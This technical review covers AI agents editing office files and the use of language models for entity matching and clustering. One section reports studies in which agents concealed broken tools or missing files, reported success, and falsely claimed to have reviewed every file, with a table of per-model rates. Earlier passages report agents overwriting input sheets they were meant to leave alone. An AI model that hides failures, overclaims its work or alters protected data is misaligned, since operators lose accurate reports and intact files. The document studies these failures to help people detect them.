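Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools, but it gives no measurements of this. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested four such products, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, on 30 difficult spreadsheet tasks, and none did better than the plain models. However, the test scored finished tasks rather than damage to the rest of the file, and it used models that are now outdated.

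In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three agent products, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Sol. Each task required certain changes to office files and required the rest to stay the same. On the 50 hardest tasks, Codex returned valid files 49 times but never met all of a task's requirements. In 35 of those 49 cases, it failed checks on parts of the spreadsheet that it was supposed to leave alone.

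Some of these failures are minor, and the automatic checks may reject some harmless differences. On 50 easier tasks, Codex made every requested change but failed eight, all because a hidden worksheet had become visible. Another product, WorkBuddy, reportedly replaced an AVERAGE formula with its current result. The number was correct, so checking the current values would not reveal the error, but it would no longer update when the source data changed.

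*MBABench* (2026), a test of financial modelling, describes agents that often overwrote the input sheets they received. In one case, ChatGPT Pro replaced the supplied assumptions sheet with its own.

### Limiting what a model may change

Chen and colleagues built RevGuard to keep a model's edits within set limits. Before the model starts, the system writes a contract that lists the files the model may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the exact passages that must remain. The contract also records which version of the files the model read. An ordinary program then checks the edit and blocks the save if the edit breaks the contract or the files have changed since the model read them.

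The researchers compared this with simpler methods on 30 tasks, using three small models. They planted faults by altering the model's draft or the underlying files before the edit was saved. The two methods that replaced passages without a contract completed 46 and 57 of 180 tasks, and let through 132 and 120 planted faults. With contracts, models completed 151 or 161 tasks, and no planted fault got through. Whole-file replacement also let no fault through, but it completed only 8 of 179 tasks. The experiment used small edits to scientific documents, and it tests the program's checks more than how often models make such mistakes themselves.

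A similar contract for the supplier list could allow changes only to the name and town in S1. This would protect the £30,000 payment and every other row, but it would still accept "Newcastle upon Tyne". *PatchWrite* (2026) found the same limitation in a system where models replace numbered lines of a manuscript. Some edits passed every automatic check without restoring the correct text. Contracts can also be too strict. In another test by Chen and colleagues, models completed slightly fewer tasks with contracts written by people than with those written by a model, and in one case a strict contract led to a refusal.

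Better tools can prevent some accidents too. Models often confuse clearing cells with deleting rows or columns, according to *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026). If a model deletes a row when it only needs to clear a wrong town, it also removes the supplier's name and payment. The system in that study gives the model a separate command that only empties cells. If the model writes code instead, the code can change the wrong cells without producing an error message, as *SheetAlign* (2026) points out.

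### When an agent does not report what went wrong

An agent that runs a whole pipeline also chooses which files to open and what to do when a step fails. It then writes a summary, which may be all the operator reads. Suppose the southern office's file fails to load, and the agent cleans and merges only the northern records without reporting the failure. The head office receives a list in which every value is correct but £30,000 of payments are missing.

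*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues deliberately gave agents broken tools, missing files or misleading sources. Guo and colleagues found that the agents would conceal the problem and report success. An operator can ask for a list of missing files and failed steps, but an agent that conceals a problem may also leave it off the list.

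Agents also leave work undone even when nothing prevents them from finishing. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and to report how they had chosen what to cover. Each set was short enough for every model to read all at once. The researchers used the log of each run to see which files the agent had read, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. A language model then judged whether the final report disclosed any gap in coverage. The table shows results for four of the 12 models and for all runs together.

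| Model | Runs | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

The agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of runs, and in 80 percent of those runs they hid the gap in their report or claimed there was none. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. These were review tasks, and an agent that must merge every file may skip fewer, since it can't produce a file's rows without reading it. The risk is probably greater for steps that leave little trace in the output, such as checking doubtful matches.

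When Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate work to subagents, coverage rose, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". So if a pipeline assigns one agent to each branch's file, the final summary may repeat a false report from any of those agents.

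A skipped file is easier to detect than a wrong repair, because the operator does not need to know the correct values. A program can compare the run's log with the list of input files and count how many records from each file reached the output. These checks would reveal that the southern file was missing, but not whether the agent had read all of a file. In Smyth and colleagues' runs, agents that had seen part of every file had often not read every line.

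## How a model decides whether two records match

After blocking, the matcher has a list of candidate pairs to decide. The simplest method is to ask a language model about each pair separately. Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023), in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, tried ten wordings of this question. One asks "Do the two entity descriptions refer to the same real-world entity?" and adds "Answer with 'Yes' if they do and 'No' if they do not". The records follow as plain text. N2 and the wrongly repaired S1 would look like this:

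- Entity 1: Tarnbrook Valve Services Ltd Newcastle upon Tyne 9120
- Entity 2: Tarnbrook Valves Newcastle upon Tyne

The researchers left out the column names because including them made results worse in early trials, so nothing marks 9120 as a tax number. A program then searches the model's reply for the word "yes". If the model refuses to answer, or writes "These are the same company", the program records a non-match, just as it would for an actual "no".

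### Matching with few or no examples

Peeters and colleagues showed in a paper at a database conference in March 2025 that large language models can match records with few or no examples. Earlier matchers such as Ditto use much smaller language models and learn from thousands of labelled pairs. The table compares the F1 scores of Ditto and of GPT-4 with no examples. The WDC benchmark contains offers from thousands of online shops, the next three contain products from pairs of websites, and the last two contain academic publications.

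| Benchmark | GPT-4, no examples | Ditto, trained on this benchmark | The same Ditto, tested on WDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDC | 0.90 | 0.85 | – |
| Abt–Buy | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Walmart–Amazon | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Amazon–Google | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| DBLP–Scholar | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| DBLP–ACM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

GPT-4's scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of the ten prompt wordings on each test set. Even so, GPT-4 roughly equalled a matcher trained on the same kind of data, and Ditto did badly on products it had not trained on.

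Small models can do better than this if their training data are more varied. Zhang, Groth and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Dive Into Cross-Dataset Entity Matching*, trained matchers on ten of eleven benchmarks and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each benchmark. A model with 1.3 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 0.875, against 0.874 for GPT-4 without this training. But GPT-4 led by 20 points on WDC, where shops' product descriptions are terse and irregular, and the small model led by 19 points on music. An organisation that uses a small matcher to save money therefore can't rely on the average to predict how well the matcher will do on its own records.

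### Wording and order

In Peeters and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 0.87 on WDC with the prompt quoted above, but 0.24 without the instruction to answer yes or no. Part of this drop may come from the program that reads the replies, since a long answer without the word "yes" counts as a "no". GPT-4o-mini scored 0.81 when the prompt asked whether two descriptions "refer to the same real-world product", but 0.21 when it asked whether they "match". This may be because descriptions of the same product often differ in their details, so in one sense they don't match.

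GPT-4 was much less sensitive to prompt wording than the other models, but no single wording was best for most models or data sets. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped in only about 61 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, and it made GPT-4o-mini worse on most benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that hand-picked examples from other data sets lowered GPT-3.5's average F1 from 0.66 to 0.59 and raised GPT-4's by one point.

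The order of the columns also affects the model's decisions. The 2025 comparison shuffled the columns between five runs, and GPT-4's average F1 barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.009, but on the music benchmark the standard deviation was 0.078. An operator who moves the price column in front of the title could change some decisions without meaning to.

Some prompts ask the model to reason before it answers. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (Bopardikar, Wang and Zou, 2025) tests such prompts on GPT-5.1-mini. In one version, the model lists the words that agree and differ, names the most important fields, and then decides whether the records match. In another, it argues for a match, argues against it, and then judges between the two arguments, which takes three calls per pair. These methods improved results in several cases but not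 consistently.

### Several records in one prompt

An operator can save money by putting several pairs in one prompt and asking for a list of answers, because the instructions aren't repeated for each pair. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs*, tested batches of up to six similar pairs, along with background facts from Wikidata, a public database. Batching cut running time substantially and tended to raise recall, but it could lower precision. The researchers suggest that evidence about one pair may influence the decision on another, in which case a pair's result can depend on which other pairs are in its batch.

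Another approach is to show the model one record and a list of candidates and ask it to choose. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Match, Compare, or Select?* on eight benchmarks, with 400 records from each and ten candidates per record. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average F1 and the reported cost of the model calls.

| Method | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide each pair separately | 0.68 | $0.46 |
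| Decide each pair separately, with six examples | 0.78 | $3.21 |
| Compare two candidates at a time | 0.84 | $1.21 |
| Choose from all ten candidates | 0.82 | $0.17 |
| Shortlist four with a smaller model, then choose | 0.86 | $0.09 |

Showing a model the candidates together helps because it reveals which details distinguish them. A model given "Cruzer Glide", "Cruzer Force" and "Extreme Pro" in one list can more easily recognise them as different SanDisk flash drives.

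The method's accuracy varied considerably with the true match's position in the list, which is one reason for shortlisting. The model also needs a "none of the above" option, or it has to choose a candidate even when none is right. Three-quarters of the records in this test had a true match. In a file where most records have none, the result would depend much more on how well the model uses that option. Choosing one candidate also assumes that the other file has no duplicates. If the northern office had listed Tarnbrook Valves twice, the model would link S1 to only one of the entries.

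The model can compare two candidates at a time and choose the one closer to the record. Wang and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the candidates the second time, because their order can affect the answer. This method can rank candidates but can't reject them all, so the researchers finished by asking the model whether the top-ranked candidate matched the record, yes or no.

### A score instead of an answer

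Fellegi and Sunter's method sends doubtful pairs to a reviewer. To find those pairs, the operator needs a score, because a plain "yes" or "no" doesn't show which decisions were close. The score can come from the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next token before it writes one. Wang and colleagues define the score as 1 + *p*(Yes) if the model answers yes and 1 − *p*(No) if it answers no. A "no" with probability 0.99 scores 0.01, while a "no" with probability 0.55 scores 0.45 and is a better candidate for review.

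Many commercial models don't make these probabilities available. Wang and colleagues also warn that they can be misleading in open models trained for conversation, because such models tend to give detailed replies rather than one-word answers. Alternatively, a classifier can replace the part of the model that writes text. It returns a score directly but needs labelled pairs for training. With either method, the operator still has to choose a threshold. If the labelled pairs used to choose it contain a much larger share of matches than the real file, the threshold will probably be too low.

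### Near the top of a benchmark

The highest scores on a large collection come from Smith and colleagues' tests on samples from OpenSanctions Pairs, released in March 2026. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.99, an open model with 14 billion parameters reached 0.98, and the rule-based matcher reached 0.91. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.95 because it was more conservative in declaring matches, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.92.

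About 77 percent of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answers "match" would get an F1 of 0.87. A third of the pairs are matches that follow automatically from other merges. If GPT-4o and the rules both got all of these right, their F1 on the remaining pairs would be about 0.98 and 0.86, a wider gap than their overall scores suggest.

Smith and colleagues conclude that pairwise matching is approaching "a practical ceiling". Analysts labeled the pairs using incomplete evidence, so some of the remaining disagreements between the models and the labels may be the analysts' mistakes. But the study did not measure how often two analysts agree on the same pair, so it can't show whether the models are as consistent as people.

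### Familiar records or easy ones

OpenSanctions uses public data, and the older benchmarks have been online for years, so models may have seen the records or even the answers in training. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues therefore tested three models on seven public benchmarks and three new data sets that they invented (*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, 2026). The table gives the F1 scores.

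| Data set | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cameras | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Watches | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Beers | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Amazon–Google | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Abt–Buy | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Walmart–Amazon | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Invented books | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Invented car parts | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
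| Invented records with 105 fields | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

ChatGPT-5 scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on the public benchmarks but only 0.81 and 0.79 on the invented books and car parts. The model may have scored higher on the public benchmarks because it was familiar with them, or the new data may be harder. Teofili and colleagues wrote some of the book records in Spanish, German and Italian, partly to increase the difficulty. They also used another language model, Mistral Nemo, to write the original descriptions and the reworded versions that count as matches. If Mistral Nemo dropped or changed an identifying detail when rewording a description, even a careful person could not match the pair.

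The last row suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. Those records are also invented, yet ChatGPT-5 scored 0.99 on them, probably because 105 fields leave plenty of evidence even after the researchers added typing errors and abbreviations. Claude's 0.80 on Walmart–Amazon also shows that a public benchmark isn't easy for every model. Measuring the effect of familiarity would require testing the same pairs under real and invented names, as Yang and colleagues did for repairs. Without such a test, the lower scores are only a reason for caution about unfamiliar records.

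Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the table scored 0.88 on Amazon–Google, but a 70-billion-parameter version never scored above 0.80 in Peeters and colleagues' tests. Differences in prompts and test samples may explain this better than differences in ability. All the models in these studies are older than the best models of late 2026, which probably score higher.

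### When a larger model does worse

Even a large trained matcher can rely on misleading clues. In *Beyond Scale and Generation* (July 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues analysed 1,215 training runs with models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On most benchmarks, models that write "yes" or "no" did about as well as models with a classifier. The exceptions were two data sets whose test pairs differed from the training pairs.

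In one dataset of film records, only 0.5 percent of the non-matching pairs in the training data had the same title, so a shared title was an almost certain sign of a match. In the test data, 28.7 percent did. The smallest classifier had a precision of 0.97, but the largest averaged 0.76 because it accepted many non-matching pairs with the same title. The largest model's precision also varied widely between runs. Recall stayed near 0.99. When the same-title pairs were spread evenly across the training and test data, models of every size reached an F1 of about 0.98.

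The study's example of such a pair is puzzling. Both records describe a film called *From Time to Time*, directed by Julian Fellowes. According to the study, they are different because their years and running times differ, but "95 minutes" and "1 hr. 35 min." are the same running time. The years are 2012 and 2009, and the 2012 record includes a price, so it may describe a later home release of the same film. If many same-title pairs are like this, some apparent false matches are errors in the answer key.

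The other data set contains book records with varying sets of fields. Most matching pairs in the test had combinations of fields that never appeared in training, and the classifiers found only 43 to 51 percent of the matches. The largest model that writes its answers found 85 percent. GPT-4.1-mini, with no training on these data, had an F1 of 0.94. A company that trains a matcher on one branch's records could likewise miss matches when another branch uses a different form.

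### Precision when matches are rare

Even if a model's error rates stay the same, its precision depends on how many of the candidate pairs are true matches. Suppose blocking passes on 10 million pairs, of which 100,000 are true matches, and the matcher has a recall of 95 percent and a false match rate of 0.5 percent. It accepts 95,000 of the true matches. It also accepts 0.5 percent of the 9.9 million different pairs, which makes 49,500 false matches. Its precision is

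95,000 / (95,000 + 49,500) ≈ 66 percent.

About one in three accepted matches is wrong. The next table shows the same matcher's results on 10 million pairs with different shares of true matches.

| Share of true matches | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750,000 | 25,000 | 99.5% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 950,000 | 45,000 | 95.5% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 95,000 | 49,500 | 65.7% | 0.78 |

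A system that is wrong about a third of the matches it reports in use would therefore score 99.5 percent precision on a test set where half the pairs are matches. Most benchmarks are less extreme, but matches still made up between 9 and 42 percent of the pairs in the nine that Zhang and colleagues used in 2026.

To reach 99 percent precision in the example without losing recall, the matcher would need a false match rate of about one in 10,000. Peeters and colleagues' test sets each have about 1,000 pairs of records that don't match. A matcher with a false match rate of 0.5 percent would make about five false matches on such a set. A matcher with a rate of one in 10,000 would usually make none, so the sets are too small to confirm that a matcher has reached that rate.

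On OpenSanctions, GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4 percent of the non-matching pairs, which hardly affected its F1 because there were so few of those pairs. If only 1 percent of candidate pairs were true matches and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 20 percent. In practice the figure would probably be higher, because the non-matching pairs in OpenSanctions are unusually hard. A blocking step had already removed the easy ones, whereas a looser blocking rule would let through many pairs that any model could reject.

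An operator can raise the share of true matches among the candidate pairs by making the blocking rule stricter, but this will also drop some true matches. Error rates measured before the change will no longer hold, because the remaining pairs will be harder to judge.

### Which pairs fool models

Product variants are hard to tell apart because most of their text is the same and a single detail distinguishes them. Peeters and colleagues give an example of two label tape listings, one for a "DYMO D1" roll of 1.9 cm by 7 m and the other for a "DYMO D1 Tape" of 12 mm by 7 m. The widths differ, but a matcher has to convert the units to detect this. The WDC benchmark comes in versions with different proportions of such near-identical pairs. In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.82 when the proportion rose from 20 to 80 percent.

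Whether a parent company and its subsidiary should match depends on the purpose. They often share a name, an address and directors, and differ only in a registration number or a word such as "Holdings". A buyer seeking a group discount may want them together, while a tax office has to keep them apart. Asking whether two records describe "the same real-world entity" doesn't settle this, so the prompt needs to state which kind of entity counts. Smith and colleagues do not report separate results for such pairs, so their high scores are of little use here.

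Relatives can share a surname, an address and sometimes a full name. A date of birth would usually distinguish a father from a son, but the typical record in OpenSanctions has only five filled fields. A model following Smith and colleagues' prompt is supposed to accept any pair without an explicit contradiction, so it will probably merge the father with the son if either record has no date of birth.

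Models also reject true matches because of small differences. In the OpenSanctions tests, they sometimes treated a date or identification number that was off by one as proof that two records described different people. Ma and colleagues describe two records of the restaurant Yujean Kang's with equivalent addresses and phone numbers. One lists the city as Los Angeles and the cuisine as Asian, and the other lists Pasadena and Chinese. The model rejected the pair until the researchers added facts from Wikidata, including that Pasadena lies in Los Angeles County. Such facts raised recall on all nine of their benchmarks, but on Amazon–Google they also lowered precision from 62 to 51 percent.

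Transliterated names are another common cause of missed matches. The same Russian or Arabic name can have several spellings in Latin letters. Smith and colleagues found that the models' errors were concentrated partly in pairs written in different scripts. Only 3.8 percent of the pairs in the collection combine Latin with another script. Even if all of these were true matches, a model could miss a fifth of them and lose only about one point of overall recall. But the missed matches would mostly affect people whose names have been transliterated, which can distort later comparisons between groups.

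## How pairwise decisions become merged records

A matcher that judges each pair separately can produce contradictory results. For example, it may match record S1 to both N1 and N2 but decide that N1 and N2 don't match each other. The clustering step still has to assign each record to a single cluster.

### Joining everything that is linked

The usual method is transitive closure. If A matches B and B matches C, the program puts all three in one cluster, and it keeps joining clusters until no accepted match links two of them. If every accepted match is correct, this adds only true matches that blocking or the matcher missed. But a single false match between two entities merges all the records in both of their clusters.

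Suppose one company has 12 records, all in one cluster, and another has 8 records in a second cluster. The clusters contain 66 and 28 true pairs. A single false match between the clusters merges them, which creates 12 × 8 = 96 false pairs. Pairwise precision falls from 100 percent to 94/190, or about 49 percent. The matcher might have rejected the other 95 pairs, but the program merges the clusters without running the matcher on them.

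Records with few filled fields are especially likely to cause this. Pavani and colleagues describe a record containing only the name "Sakura Sushi". It matches a restaurant of that name in Portland with a score of 0.91 and another in Seattle with 0.88, because it has no phone number or address to conflict with either. Transitive closure then merges the two restaurants, although the matcher never compared them. The Walmart engineers require a higher score when two records share fewer filled fields, and they reject pairs whose identifiers conflict. On a music benchmark, these rules raised the share of records that belong to their cluster's main entity from 78 to 90 percent.

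Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* that the danger from false matches grows with the size of the file. In *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, Gui and Shen (2026) proved that the damage from a single false merge depends only on the two entities involved, not on how many others the file contains. But a larger file usually contains more false matches, and several of them can chain many entities together.

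Some systems also use transitivity to save money by skipping every pair whose answer follows from earlier answers. This removes the contradictions that might have exposed an error. Suppose A, B and C are records of the same publication. The model correctly matches A with B but wrongly rejects B with C. The system then infers, without checking, that A and C differ. The result has two wrong answers but no contradiction. *TransClean* (2025), a method for finding false matches, instead runs the matcher on the implied pairs. According to the paper, false matches tend to create larger groups, which gives the method more implied pairs to test.

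### Comparing with one representative

Another way to stop errors from spreading is to choose one record to represent each cluster and compare new records only with that one. A false match then adds a single record instead of a whole cluster. However, this method can miss a record that resembles another member of the cluster but not the representative. If "Tarnbrook Valves Ltd" represents a cluster that also contains "TVL (Tarnbrook)", a new record containing only "TVL" may be left out.

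Pavani and colleagues compared transitive closure with such a method and with a compromise they call verified merge. Verified merge first builds small clusters around representatives. If an accepted pair connects two clusters, it takes up to three records from each and has the matcher compare them all. A single rejection keeps the clusters apart. The table shows the F1 scores over pairs.

| Data set | Records | One representative | Transitive closure | Verified merge |
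|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cora (citations) | 1,879 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Settlements | 3,054 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| DBLP–Scholar | 66,879 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| MusicBrainz | 193,750 | 0.54 | 0.000 | 0.28 |
| NCV | 5,000,000 | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

On Cora, the representative method had a precision of 0.99, but its F1 implies that it found only about a fifth of the true pairs. On the two largest data sets, transitive closure chained unrelated records into huge clusters and produced almost nothing usable. In a separate comparison on NCV, the best matcher reached an F1 of 0.99 on held-out test pairs. The two tests may not have used identical settings, but the gap shows that a good score on pairs can be a poor guide to the quality of the clusters.

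Pavani and colleagues suggest that transitive closure is safe when precision before this step is above 0.9. In their own results on the settlements data, however, precision fell from 0.99 with representatives to 0.72 with transitive closure, because the program chained similar but distinct places together.

The order of comparisons also affects how many pairs are wrongly separated. Gui and Shen simulated 100 records of one entity and a matcher that wrongly labels pairs "different" 10 percent of the time. The system wrongly separated 17 percent of the pairs when it first compared one fixed record with all the others, and 46 percent when it compared pairs in random order.

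Real errors are less evenly spread. In a test with answers from a small Qwen model on Cora, asking about the most similar pairs first produced 0.85 wrong pairs in the result for each wrong answer, compared with 1.23 for the fixed record and 2.31 for random order. The model rarely erred on the very similar pairs that held the clusters together. Spreading the same number of errors evenly raised the figure for most-similar-first to 3.48.

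### Using the pattern of links

Two clusters of 12 and 8 records with one link between them lack the other 95 possible links. Several clustering methods treat this pattern as evidence that the clusters should stay separate. Louvain and Leiden start with each record in its own cluster and move records between clusters as long as this leaves more links inside clusters and fewer between them. In label propagation, each record repeatedly takes the most common cluster label among its neighbours.

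Lauren and colleagues tested eleven clustering methods on three simulated files and on 6.9 million records from South Africa's HIV laboratory data. These three methods were among the most accurate. Compared with transitive closure, the best method removed 66 percent of the avoidable error on a simulated file of 50,000 records and 37 percent on the HIV data. Avoidable error excludes matches that blocking had already dropped. Most of the gain came from recovering missed matches. On the HIV data, recall rose by 2.5 points and precision by 0.8. Transitive closure already had high precision on these files, so there were few dense groups joined by a single false link that needed splitting.

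The pattern can also mislead, because the records of many different people called John may be weakly linked to one another, and a clustering method can merge them just because there are so many links. Lauren and colleagues therefore removed weak links first, then rejoined clusters that had a very strong link. They also had scores from Fellegi and Sunter's method, which a matcher that outputs only yes or no doesn't provide.

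*Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (Wang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system that combines the matching and clustering steps. The system decides easy cases from the labels of neighbouring records and uses its limited model calls for the uncertain ones. It outperformed earlier systems on eight benchmarks.

### Grouping a set at once

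LLM-CER has a model group batches of records by entity instead of judging pairs. In *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models*, Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025) found that the model worked best with nine records from about four entities, with similar records next to each other. Accuracy fell markedly in sets of more than nine or ten records. The system therefore divides a block of 27 records into three sets. After the model groups the records in each set, the system picks one representative from each group, has the model group the representatives, and repeats this until nothing more merges.

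With GPT-4o-mini on Cora, this took about 280 model calls and cost $0.03, compared with 30,230 calls and $0.67 when each pair was judged separately. Accuracy was slightly higher (0.90 against 0.88). On two other data sets, accuracy was about equal and the cost fell by a factor of three to four.

After each call, a program checks whether any record is more similar to a record in another group than to the least similar member of its own. If so, it moves the record next to the group it resembles and asks the model again. This catches groupings that look odd, but it would probably miss a group that wrongly combines two companies with nearly the same name. *LLM-CER*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, describes a newer version in which a person can take over this check.

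Early mistakes are also hard to correct. The system treats groups from the same set as different entities and doesn't put them together again in the next round. If the model groups S1 with N2 and leaves N1 apart, and N2 then represents its group, the system never shows S1 to the model in later rounds.

### A cluster that grows while the model works

Many organisations receive new records every day and add them to existing clusters instead of clustering everything again. A program can show a language model the records already in a cluster and ask whether the new one belongs. This seems sensible because 16 spellings of a company's name contain more information than one, but it also means the prompt changes each time the cluster grows.

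*Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of records shown to a model affects its matching decision. The study used supplier records from French public contracts, where a registry number identifies each company, and chose 266 companies with at least 17 records each. The models saw 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 records of a company, described to them as verified, and each longer list contained the shorter ones. They then decided whether a new record belonged to the same company.

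The new record stayed the same while the list grew. For each company, the researchers used another of its records and two records of other companies with similar names, giving 266 true matches and 532 false ones. The models saw names, cities and postcodes but not the registry numbers. The table shows percentages, except in the last two columns, which show AUC values.

| Model | False match rate, 1 record | False match rate, 16 records | Recall, 1 record | Recall, 16 records | AUC, 1 record | AUC, 16 records |
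|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 58.6 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 37.6 | 22.2 | 86.1 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5 | 36.8 | 18.4 | 87.6 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 81.2 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1 | 17.7 | 14.3 | 44.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4 | 24.1 | 2.6 | 62.4 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 11 | 71 | – | – |
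| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 0 | 53 | – | – |

The false match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the six open models. The researchers tested two Claude models on 100 of the companies with reasoning switched off, and the rate rose by 24.0 points in Claude Sonnet 5 and 22.0 in Claude Haiku 5.5. With reasoning on, Sonnet 5's rate still rose from 4.5 to 25.0 percent. These rates are for companies with deliberately similar names and would be far lower over all pairs in a file.

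### A lower bar or better judgement

Recall rose even more than the false match rate, but this doesn't show that the longer list made the model better at telling companies apart. A model can also find more true matches by accepting more pairs overall.

The ROC curve separates the effect of the threshold from the model's ability to tell true matches from false ones. To draw it, the researchers rank all the new records by the model's score and move the threshold down the ranking. At each point they plot the share of true matches accepted against the share of false matches accepted. Lowering the threshold moves the model along its curve, so it accepts more of both. A model that tells them apart better has a higher curve, so it accepts more true matches for the same share of false ones.

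AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen matching pair higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-32B, AUC rose modestly, from 0.72 to 0.80, while the false match rate became eight times as high. Most of the change came from a lower threshold for calling a pair a match.

Han and colleagues confirmed this by raising the threshold for the 16-record list until the false match rate returned to its one-record level. Qwen2.5-32B then found 10.7 percent of the true matches, down from 18.0 percent with one record, and two other models also did worse. Only Qwen3-32B clearly improved, from 42.5 to 51.6 percent.

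The false match rate probably rises because each additional record brings details that a different entity's record may share, such as a city, a legal form or a word in the name, while the details that set that record apart stay the same. Four records were enough to produce most of the rise. The length of the prompt was not the cause, because repeating the first record 16 times lowered the rate in five of the six open models.

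Some models wrongly matched companies to a list of records when they would have rejected them against each record individually. When Qwen2.5-32B saw all 16 records together, it wrongly accepted 36.8 percent of the similar companies, compared with 23.1 percent when it judged the records one at a time and a single yes was enough. It was also more confident when it saw the records together, giving 31.6 percent of the false matches a probability above 0.99, compared with 0.9 percent when it saw only the first record. Sending only low-probability decisions to a reviewer would miss these high-confidence errors.

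### One intruder brings in others

The researchers also tested what happens after a false match. They showed a model either four verified records, or three verified records and an intruder from a different company. They then offered a second record from the intruder's company. Qwen3-32B accepted it in 33.0 percent of cases when the list was clean and in 64.9 percent when the list included the intruder. The rate also rose by 16 to 24 percentage points in the other five open models.

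The Claude results show the same pattern but are less certain. Haiku 5.5's rate rose from 7.5 to 14.2 percent. Sonnet 5's rose from 13.2 to 24.5 percent with reasoning and from 11.3 to 17.0 percent without it, though this last increase could be due to chance.

So if N2 is wrongly added to the cluster for Tarnbrook Valves, later records of Tarnbrook Valve Services are more likely to be added too. The errors then fall repeatedly on one pair of companies instead of spreading across the file, which can distort analyses that depend on the sizes of the largest suppliers, such as measures of market concentration.

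### Where the bar stays put

The false match rate rose little or not at all for records from Czech and Bulgarian public contracts, which contain a full street address. A single record was usually enough to identify the company. With one record on the list, the open models found 77 to 99 percent of true matches, compared with 3 to 42 percent for the French companies. More records added little, and the change in the false match rate ranged from a fall of 9.3 points to a rise of 2.0 points.

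An address alone doesn't guarantee this. A full address keeps the first intruder out more reliably, but it doesn't prevent further false matches once one has been accepted. When Han and colleagues added street addresses to the French records, the false match rate still rose by 15.4 to 35.3 points. Even on the Czech and Bulgarian records, one intruder on a list of four records raised Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance of that intruder's second record from 2.4 to 67.5 percent.

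The prompt format matters too. The effect persisted when the models chose between two clusters, and in most tests with reworded instructions. But when the models had to sort all the records into groups, as in LLM-CER, they tended to make the opposite mistake, leaving the new record out.

Most companies have too few records for this to matter. In the French data, 88 percent have only one supplier record. The 266 companies in the test account for about 5 percent of the records, but they won nearly 10 percent of the contract lots that went to suppliers with a valid registry number.

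### Setting the threshold on labelled data

To test remedies, Han and colleagues ran a more realistic pipeline on 2,572 records of easily confused companies. The records arrived one at a time, and the model compared each with up to three likely clusters. At the usual threshold of 0.5, every open model had a higher F1 when shown the whole cluster (at most 16 records) than when shown only its first record, but Qwen2.5-14B's precision fell from 0.74 to 0.61. An operator who compares only F1 scores would choose to show the whole cluster and might not notice the additional false matches.

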